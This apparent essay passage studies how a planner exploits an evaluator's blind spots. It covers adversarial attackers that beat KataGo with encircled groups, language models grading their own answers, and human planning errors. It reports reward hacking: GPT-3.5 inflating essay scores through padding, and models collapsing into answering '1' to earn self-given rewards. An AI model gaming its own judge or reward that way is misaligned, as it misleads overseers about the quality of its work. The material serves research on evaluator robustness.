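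Training a new attacker against the repaired version took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The table shows how often the attacker beat the original KataGo, which needs only about 128 visits per move to play better than any human. The attacker used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
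|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker is weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked as a beginner on a public Go server. It beats KataGo only because it has learned which positions KataGo evaluates wrongly.

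### The encircled group

The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could often save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring and wins.

For most of such a game, KataGo's value output puts its own chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, and according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it can stay high many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

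The ring itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo gave the two positions very different evaluations. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would come back round, so the network would count the same liberties again and overestimate the group's safety.

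People can learn the attacker's method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs. The blind spot therefore covers a broad class of positions that a person can recognise and bring about.

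The weakness also isn't specific to KataGo's network. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that beat top professionals. Using one of these programs to check KataGo's moves would give less protection than one might expect from a separate evaluator, because the networks learned in similar ways and share the mistake.

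However, a network can learn to judge such games correctly. When the first attacker used the earlier passing trick, its own value output predicted that it would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's, but it had trained on games of this kind.

### Why more search helped only partly

KataGo's search rates a move by averaging the network's values for the positions that could follow it. If the network overrates the ring in all these positions, averaging more of them doesn't remove the error. The search has to look far enough ahead to reach positions where the capture is obvious.

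Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 visits per move. In each game, they returned to the last position from which KataGo could still have won and let it search longer. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

But that attacker had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, while the final attacker had trained against up to 131,072. In samples of 25 wins by each, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand against the earlier attacker and 8.4 against the final one. The extra two moves make the search much larger. If five moves are worth considering at each turn, there are about 16,000 ways to continue for six moves and 390,000 for eight.

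The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo, using a million visits, had lost to the final attacker, and gave KataGo a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. So KataGo's search did expose some of its evaluator's errors, but the attacker learned to exploit errors that the search did not find.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions with encircled groups. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

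Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each of them:

- More training on hand-picked positions, as Wu had done. After two new attackers beat the December 2023 network, Wu added positions from their games as well.
- Nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker.
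- A different kind of network, called a vision transformer, trained from scratch by self-play. Wu had suggested that the usual kind, which builds up its judgment from small neighbourhoods of the board, might cause the mistake.

The table shows how often new attackers won at different search budgets. A dash means that the paper doesn't state a figure.

| Program attacked | How the attacker won | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
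|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with many threatened stones | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

The gift in the first row is a new trick. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This revives a group the attacker had lost. KataGo's network misjudged the exchange even though it receives the information it needs, a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

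Each defence worked well against the attackers that KataGo had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the previous attackers if it used at least a little search. But it had become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original network. Training the attackers had taken 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, so continuing until no new attack works would take a lot of computing power.

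Nearly all these attacks look alike to people, and someone who can stop one can stop the rest. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur who took over at the right moment would make the correct move almost every time. KataGo has to learn each shape of ring separately, which suggests that its training has not taught it the general concept.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the vision transformer had it too. A program that only plays opponents that evaluate positions the same way may never face one that exploits its mistakes. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or continuing to train the program while someone attacks it. KataGo's network was fixed during the tests, so it could make the same mistake in hundreds of games, whereas a person who lost this way would probably be more careful next time.

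### Where things stand in 2026

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists these attacks among the known flaws of programs that learn by self-play. KataGo's training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers, so it is unclear whether they are harder to exploit than earlier ones.

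In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin started the deciding game with a two-stone handicap in his favour and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The players mostly competed for territory in that game, without a fierce battle in the middle, so it provides little evidence about encircled groups.

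### Reaching a blind spot and recognising one

The Go experiments offer some support for the claim that a planner seldom fools an evaluator that shares its model. KataGo played 57 million games against itself, but rings of this kind are very rare in normal play. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Only an opponent trained specifically against KataGo brought these positions about regularly.

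KataGo's own search doesn't seek out rings, plausibly because building one gains nothing. The network treats a ring as safe, but an ordinary connected group is usually safe too. An outside opponent, like the saboteur in the look-alike diamond case, also looks for errors that the program's own search would never pursue.

But KataGo's record against itself makes its judgment look better than it is. Even when a ring forms in one of these games, the opponent uses the same network, so it also mistakenly rates the ring as safe and is unlikely to attack it. The ring can therefore survive, and training on that result reinforces the value output's mistake.

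KataGo's search also failed to detect the danger once it arose. The evaluator rated the ring of stones as safe, so the planner didn't search for a way to save it, and thousands of further evaluations by the same network mostly gave the same result. This counts against the idea that a capable planner will detect its evaluator's blind spots just by searching longer.

Two separate probabilities determine how often such a system fails:

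chance of failure = (chance that a fooling position arises) × (chance that the system doesn't recognise it).

Suppose one self-play game in 10,000 leads to a ring that the other side could capture, and KataGo misses the danger 97% of the time. Even if the other side always took advantage, KataGo would lose only about one game in 10,000 this way. Against an opponent that creates such a ring in every game, it would lose 97% of them, although it would be no worse at spotting the danger. A good record in ordinary play therefore doesn't show that a program recognises the danger.

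A system can avoid a trap without recognising it. At one stage of its training, Wang and colleagues' attacker beat strong versions of KataGo but did worse against a much weaker early version. The researchers think that the weak version didn't recognise the trap either, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones. They also examined ten games that the attacker lost to a stronger version. The attacker had set up a ring, or something close to one, in all ten, but in four it missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning.

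The defences differ in which of the two probabilities they reduce. The rule against early passing prevents a particular mistake without improving KataGo's judgment. In some positions where passing is correct, it also forces KataGo to make a move that loses stones. Training on encircled groups helps KataGo recognise them, but so far only in shapes close to those in the training games.

The argument for a shared model mainly concerns the first probability. It gives reasons why a planner seldom proposes plans that its evaluator misjudges, but not why the evaluator would recognise such a plan if someone else suggested it. The family looking for a holiday house judges quiet by the distance to a main road, and may seldom come across a house beside a runway in their own search. But if the owner of such a house learns how they judge quiet, the owner can send them advertisements for it.

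## Language models that grade their own answers

During training, KataGo's network played both sides of almost every game, so neither side exploited the other's mistakes. A similar problem can arise when a language model writes an answer and the same model, or a copy with different instructions, judges it. The writer is the planner and the judge is the evaluator. Developers use such judgments to revise one answer over several rounds, to choose among many answers, or to reward the model in training. Of these uses, training selects most strongly for answers that the judge rates highly.

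### Errors that writer and judge share

A model that misreads a picture will probably misread it again when it checks its answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this with six small open models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

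To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model wrote them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. Every model's odds of accepting an error were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. For example, a judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

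In this comparison, the main difference is whether the planner and the evaluator share a model, and sharing one made the evaluator worse at catching mistakes. The experiments with image generators had no such comparison.

Hiding the first answer from the judge does little to help. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, so seeing an error proposed is not the only reason the judge accepts it.

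Different models share errors too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of two models that judge the same claims. If each model misjudges 10% of claims, both would misjudge 1% of claims if their errors were independent, about 3% at a correlation of 0.25, and 10% if their errors always coincided. The paper cites earlier findings that the correlation rises as models become more capable, so a stronger second model may be a less independent judge.

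Asking the same judge repeatedly reduces missed errors only up to a limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this limit by giving each wrong answer its own chance of getting past the judge. Suppose 90% of a writer's errors each have a 30% chance of getting past a check, and the other 10% always do. One check misses 37% of the errors and five checks miss 10.2%, but no number of checks can bring the share missed below 10%. If every error had the same 37% chance of getting past each check, five checks would miss only 0.7%.

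### Preferring one's own writing

The 2026 evidence is mixed on self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it, and three showed almost no bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human raters, found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related writer. In translation tests, *M-GATE* (2026) found self-preference mainly in a Google judge, and little or none in judges from Anthropic and OpenAI after controlling for quality.

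Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model's answers often are better. On tasks with checkable answers, this explains most of strong judges' self-preference, according to research cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an earlier explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. When the comparison included only highly predictable answers, judges still favoured their own code but showed almost no self-preference on health questions.

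A judge's general preference for its own model's writing matters less when all the answers come from that model, because adding a point to every answer doesn't change their ranking. But a judge can give its own model's answers low scores overall and still miss the mistakes that the model tends to make.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were worse at telling working code from faulty code when they rated it in the conversation where they had written it than in a fresh one.

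### Revising an answer over several rounds

In the mildest of the three arrangements, the judge repeatedly comments on an answer and the writer revises it. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds on the medical questions. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, with the judge's approval, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Once the judge had accepted an error, little prompted the writer to correct it.

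More rounds of revision can also make good answers worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B gradually fell as it revised its solutions. When the model instead solved each problem from scratch several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts. A wrong draft in the conversation seems to make the model more likely to repeat the error in later drafts, whereas a fresh attempt has a chance of avoiding it.

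An older experiment compared the judge's scores with human ones. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model scored each essay and suggested changes, another copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. Three people graded each version by the same criteria, without seeing the discussion between the copies.

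With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge's and human scores agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays improved.

Another copy of GPT-3.5, which was given only the finished essays, produced scores close to the human ones. It had the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) as the judge in the loop, so shared weights alone can't explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues therefore varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge were given. The judge's scores were clearly inflated when both were given one round, and more so when both were given three. When one was given one round and the other three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, although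 with 23 essays per arrangement the study could have missed a smaller gap.

This seems to conflict with the medical results, where models favoured their own errors even in a fresh conversation. The tasks may explain the difference. A mistake about an X-ray comes from how the model reads images, which a new conversation doesn't change, while an opinion about what makes an essay deep can develop during a discussion.

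The text that received inflated scores was ordinary prose, unlike the random patterns that fool image classifiers. In one example from Pan and colleagues, a student describes how few members of a school choral speaking team came to practice. GPT-3.5 polished the wording in the first two revisions and returned the essay unchanged in the third. Then it added more and more sentences at the end about empathy, inclusion and a "leadership philosophy". The judge's score for depth rose from 6 for the student's version to 9 after four revisions, although the added sentences were a familiar kind of padding.

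### Choosing among many samples

In the second arrangement, the model writes many answers and uses its own scores to pick which one to keep. This can fail because none of the answers is good or because the model fails to pick a good one.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) gives an example of the first failure. In its experiment, a model that answers questions about videos could zoom in, crop and fetch more frames while writing its answers. This didn't change the share of 500 questions for which at least one sampled answer was correct, so the extra evidence wouldn't have improved accuracy even if a perfect judge had picked the answers.

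*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) isolates the second failure by using only problems for which the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. The sample to which the model gave the highest probability was right for 76% of the problems in one test and 63% in another. In the number game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, taking the most common answer failed 24.7% of the time. A verifier trained for the purpose failed 3.1% of the time on the same samples.

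Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had already worked out how the two failures interact. They describe the writer by its coverage, which measures how much more likely good answers would have to become to reach a given target. If the target is to write as the model does but give only good answers, and a share g of its samples are good, the coverage number is 1/g. Smaller numbers are better. They describe the judge by its average squared error on the writer's samples. They prove that, for any way of choosing among samples, there are cases where the average quality falls short of the target by at least

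¼ × √(coverage number × average squared error).

The formula is simpler for a judge that scores quality from 0 to 1, gets a share m of the answers completely wrong and scores the rest exactly right. The shortfall is then at least ¼ × √(m/g), where g is the share of good answers, so this minimum rises as misjudged answers become more common relative to good ones. If the judge is wrong about one answer in 2,500, the shortfall is at least 0.05 when one sample in 100 is good, 0.16 when one in 1,000 is, and 0.5 when one in 10,000 is. The diffusion planners had the same trade-off between rare good plans and rare plans that fool the evaluator.

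Coverage depends only on the writer, so sharing a model can improve this limit only by reducing the judge's error on the writer's samples. That could happen if the judge learned from similar text, as the statistical argument assumes. But the medical results suggest that a judge makes more errors on its own model's wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a certain threshold. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more samples, while the judge's score for the chosen answers kept rising. The judge was a separate model, so the experiment illustrates the limit but doesn't test the effect of sharing. Their selection method penalises answers whose probability it would have to raise far above the probability the writer gives them, and its accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

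The kind of mistake that gets chosen depends on the score. When the answer is chosen by a vote among a model's own samples, the winner is usually complete and readable, and if it is wrong, it is the model's most common mistake. Suppose 40% of the samples share one mistake, 30% are correct, and the rest are scattered over many other answers. A vote over thousands of samples will almost never be right, even though a single sample is right 30% of the time. A score based on raw probability can select stranger mistakes, such as the empty translations that won when translation systems ranked samples by their own probability.

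### Training on self-given rewards

The third arrangement uses the model's judgments as training rewards, so the search changes the model that writes the answers. In the most common version, the model answers each problem several times, and training reinforces the answers that agree with the majority. Other versions reward the model for being confident.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five such rewards on a small model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, and with majority voting it matched or exceeded the results of training on correct answers. Accuracy then fell as training continued, while the self-given reward kept rising. The most stable settings they found delayed this decline to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports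 similar failures for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics, which remained stable with majority voting but not with a confidence reward.

In experiments by He and colleagues, how the model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, as searching for the most probable translation had. Rewards for average confidence per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and a third measure of confidence failed more gradually.

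An earlier study by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out this pattern in detail. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. On two sets of problems, it improved about as much as a model trained on the correct answers. On a third, harder set, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers, then collapsed. After 1,200 steps, its answer to every problem was "1", surrounded by unrelated words.

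A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all its answers agree. Unlike the padded essays, this output is unusual text that exploits the judge. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in which a model reasons correctly and then writes "0" as its final answer.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the training problems was enough to find this point.
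- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, so that the model could no longer change its own targets.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for as long as they trained.

The first remedy requires outside answers. The second uses a frozen copy of the same model as the judge, and it performed about as well as the version that kept updating the targets.

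### Why wrong votes can help and then do harm

He and colleagues explain the early gains as sharpening. If a round of training fully optimised the reward for matching the majority answer, with a penalty for drift, it would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its answers changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 it just became more certain.

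This can't be the whole explanation, because a model can also improve on problems where its majority answer was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step combines many problems. A single problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. They calculated that in one batch, the combined update raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

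The errors cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes add up to about ten times one push if their directions are random, and to a hundred times one push if their directions are the same. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majority votes behaved like random pushes, whereas correct labels shared a direction. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length.

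The judge here is a vote among the writer's own samples, so the two share every error. Whether training improves the model therefore depends on how correlated its errors are across different problems. Wilson and colleagues expect self-given rewards to fail where many errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception. In their experiments, training on correct answers finished ahead of training on self-given rewards even without such a common source.

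A common error can also develop during training. He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the reward. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems can be worse. Each problem pushes the model towards its current majority answer for that problem. But problems also share parameters, and some of these affect all answers at once, for example by making a particular number more likely. With N problems, each gets 1/N of the training, so its answer takes N times as long to settle. The shared push grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so it has longer to take over. In a simplified model, collapse begins at about

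N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

problems, where δ is the initial random imbalance towards one answer, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, and G is larger when the model is less certain.

For problems with two possible answers and a vote of three, G is about 0.70 if the model starts out 60% sure of its preferred answers and 0.026 if it starts out 75% sure. Other things equal, the surer model could train on about 27 times as many problems before collapsing. If the simplified model starts out more than about 79% sure, it doesn't collapse. Ding also trained a small network. Removing the shared push from it prevented the collapse, and restoring the push brought the collapse back.

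Both accounts can be true if the shared error starts too small to affect the direction of training and grows later. A test of the early steps would then show harmless, scattered errors and give little warning of the collapse.

### When checking is easier than writing

The case for letting a model judge its own answers is that checking an answer can be much easier than writing one. Solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a solution only requires putting it back into the equation. A mistake made while solving the equation need not affect the check.

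He and colleagues tested this with Countdown. The model tried to reach the target number, then judged whether its own calculation did so, and training rewarded it for a favourable verdict. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to produce answers that exploited flaws in its own judging. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and the model kept getting better at the game. It improved much more than when it was rewarded for confidence. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%.

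Success depended on how well the model could check answers. The smaller of the two models not trained to follow instructions improved with only one of two sets of judging instructions, while the version trained to follow instructions improved with both. The experiment also covers only one task, which is unusually favourable because a judge that does the arithmetic correctly can't be wrong.

Medical images lack this advantage, because checking an answer about whether a scan shows a fracture requires much the same reading of the scan as giving the answer did. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also found that a model was less likely to correct plausible errors when it was shown wrong answers that it hadn't written. The model changed its answer 99% of the time when the wrong answer belonged to a different question, 93% when it was on topic but clearly wrong, and 75% when it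 was plausible. A model's own errors tend to seem plausible to it, so they are among the hardest for it to catch.

Jin and colleagues tried to make checking easier. Their method has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a narrow question about what is visible in the image. A fresh copy of the same model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation decides whether the first answer stands. In a trial of this idea, the check overturned only 23.9% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, along with 12.1% of the correct ones. The check can't start when the model makes the same mistake twice, because there is no disagreement to turn into a question.

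## People judging their own plans

Turner bases his case partly on how people plan. He says he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions and is seldom badly misled by one of his own. Psychologists have studied both which options come to mind and how well people judge their own plans.

### What comes to mind

In team sports, a player's first idea is often the best one. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, showed handball players game situations and asked them to think of possible moves and choose one. About 60% of the players chose the first move they had thought of. Search strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions. *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection* reports a similar pattern in children, who thought of only a few options, with the better ones first. A time limit made them think of fewer but better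 options.

We would expect this if past success had shaped the ideas that come to players. It doesn't prove that considering more options leads to worse choices, since better players may both think of fewer moves and choose better ones. First ideas are also less reliable for people with less experience. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that weaker chess players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

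Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) tested the role of past success more directly in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. In nine experiments with 3,972 people, participants typically considered two to four options, which matches Turner's impression of himself.

In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything chewy. They chose a dinner, then listed every dish that had come to mind. They rated 66% of these dishes above the midpoint for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% above the midpoint for how well they suited the restrictions. They rated 85% of the dishes they chose above the midpoint for suitability. Past liking mostly determined which dishes people considered, and they then chose among them based on the present situation.

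To rule out other explanations, the researchers gave each month of the year a random value from 1 to 12 points and had people learn the values over 132 choices. They then asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The points no longer mattered, as participants knew, but months with high values still came to mind more often. The effect was modest, and the fitted trend in three experiments put the odds of coming to mind about 1.3 to 1.4 times as high for a month worth 12 points as for a month worth 1 point. Once people had thought of a month, its points had no detectable effect on whether they chose it.

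People can't easily stop thinking of options they like. When Morris and colleagues asked people which dinner they would least want, dishes they liked still came to mind. This was more than six times as likely as a disliked dish coming to mind when people chose the dinner they most wanted.

These results support the first premise of the statistical argument, that plans which worked have more influence on what a planner proposes. They are less favourable to the idea that sharing a world model is what protects people from plans that fool their own judgement. In these experiments, people proposed options based on how good those options had usually been, but chose between them based on how good they would be now. The choice could therefore correct a poor suggestion, such as steak after dental surgery.

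Morris and colleagues also simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions, for which carrying out one action takes as long as evaluating 25. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the agent did best by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the highest past value. But this agent's evaluations are always correct, so it stops early only to save time. People may likewise stop at three plans because thinking is slow, and a planner that thinks faster would then have less reason to stop there.

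### Likely and good

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, studied how what people think of depends on what is common and what is good. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for each of 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person might watch in a day. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the typical first answer lay between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance.

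In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it in a week, with a grade for how healthy that amount was. Some participants learned that flubbing was good for them, others that long sessions were dangerous. Asked for the first amount that came to mind, those in the "healthy" groups gave 60 minutes on average and those in the "unhealthy" groups 34. Their estimates of the average amount were much closer together, at 49 and 41 minutes. The best of the formulas that the researchers compared was

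chance of coming to mind ∝ (how common the amount is) × (how good it is) + a small constant.

Apart from the constant, this formula has the same form as the distribution that Diffuser is meant to sample its plans from. It is the closest match in the human evidence to a planner that samples from what it has learned and favours what it values. Without the constant, the fitted formula makes the healthiest amounts only about 20 times as likely to come to mind as equally common amounts with the worst grades. An amount a thousand times rarer would therefore seldom come to mind, however healthy it was.

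However, "good" in this formula means what people believe is good. If the health grades had been wrong, participants would presumably have thought of harmful amounts more often.

### Plans that take longer than expected

People are often wrong about their own plans even when they consider only one plan. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish various tasks, then recorded or asked when they actually finished.

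| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School projects, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The averages leave out tasks that students still hadn't finished when the researchers last checked, including four theses. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then. On average, students were 74% certain that they would finish their school assignments on time, about twice the percentage who did. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

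In recordings of students thinking aloud, an average of 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. This suggests that they judged the plan by imagining it succeeding, and so overlooked whatever it left out.

Buehler and colleagues also had other students predict when the tutorial students would finish. Some of these observers read only the planner's own thoughts and the planner's predicted finishing time, yet 59% of them mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the planners. Across all groups, observers predicted an average of 8.5 days and planners 5.5, while the true average was 6.8. The observers were no more accurate overall, but they were too pessimistic where the planners were too optimistic. A separate evaluator helped here because it made different mistakes from the planner, as in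 some of the tests on language models.

The experiments also give reason to doubt the reflective argument's assumption that an agent aware of its own errors will allow for them. Students knew that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but reminding them of this just before they made a prediction didn't remove their optimism. It disappeared only when they also worked out what their record implied for the current task and described how the task could turn out that way. Their average prediction, 7.0 days, was then right, but individual predictions were still off by 1.9 days on average, about as much as without the exercise. Like Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse, the exercise lowered people's expectations but didn't help them identify which plans would run late.

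Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. If someone underestimates every plan by a similar amount, the ranking of the plans doesn't change, so students who underestimated their times didn't necessarily choose bad plans. Underestimating does harm when people use the estimate to decide whether to start at all. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but a reduced version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

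### Looking for reasons

In motivated reasoning, wanting a conclusion to be true affects how a person searches for reasons. Suppose the family really wants a house with a pool, and reads reviews to find out whether it is quiet. The house is noisy, but one visitor in five calls it quiet. If the family stops reading once it finds such a review, it has an 89% chance of finding one in the first ten. Every review is genuine, so the family may believe it has properly checked whether the house is quiet.

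This is a problem for Turner's distinction between an agent that cares about results and one that cares about its own approval. The family wants a quiet week and doesn't want to deceive itself, but its search still favours whatever gets the house approved. The search also looks small from outside, because the family considers only one house while selecting among many possible reasons for choosing it.

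Buehler and colleagues found that students gave more temporary causes for their own late work than for a friend's. On a seven-point scale of how temporary the cause was, judges rated the students' explanations 4.7 on average for their own work and 3.8 for a friend's. If the cause of a failure won't recur, a person needn't allow for it next time. But the students chose which failures to describe, so the causes may really have been unusual.

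People may distort evidence even when they don't strongly want a particular conclusion. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, describe an account in which people form an early opinion of an option and then interpret new information to fit it. Under this account, a person who likes a plan at first will overrate it more as they think about it.

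### Sects and ideologies

Wei Dai raised a more serious kind of error in the comments on one of Turner's essays. He argued that people already consider a few plans and reflect on how they think, as Turner recommends, but still fairly often invent or join cults and extreme ideologies. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had optimised the ideas to win followers, so the victims hadn't fooled themselves.

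Dai answered that many strange religions and philosophies come from people who sincerely tried to answer hard questions for themselves. He later pointed to Heaven's Gate, an American religious group in which 39 members killed themselves in 1997. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and said he now considered dangerous thoughts more common than he had before. But he didn't think this affected his main point, that an agent searching for the highest possible score would do far worse.

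Dai then argued that an AI should be compared with a whole society. To be as capable as a society, an AI might have to search as much as all the society's members combined. It might also search further from familiar ideas, where dangerous thoughts could be more common. Suppose one person in 100,000 sincerely reasons their way into a ruinous idea each year. Most people would never do so, but a society of ten million would produce a hundred such ideas a year. An AI that did as much thinking, equally well, would also produce about a hundred.

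In a society, however, most people reject such an idea, so it mainly harms the thinker and a few followers. A single agent that accepts one may act on it in everything it does. Copies of the agent could check each other, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Turner added that the major religions had presumably evolved to spread without anyone designing them to. This explains how an idea can become very persuasive without a deceiver, but it doesn't fully answer Dai. If an AI did a society's worth of thinking by passing ideas among many copies or processes, the most persuasive ideas could spread there too. Dai proposed working out what correct reasoning is, so that people and AIs could consider any plan safely or at least know which ones to avoid.

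### When someone else tunes the input

Scams and engineered foods are weaker evidence about self-deception, because someone else searched for what would fool the person. A snack maker that tests 100 recipes and sells the one people eat most of has applied about 6.6 bits of selection before a customer opens a packet. Swindlers can do the same by keeping the wording that gets the most replies. Like the trained attacks on KataGo, these cases show that blind spots exist, but they don't show how often people would run into them on their own.

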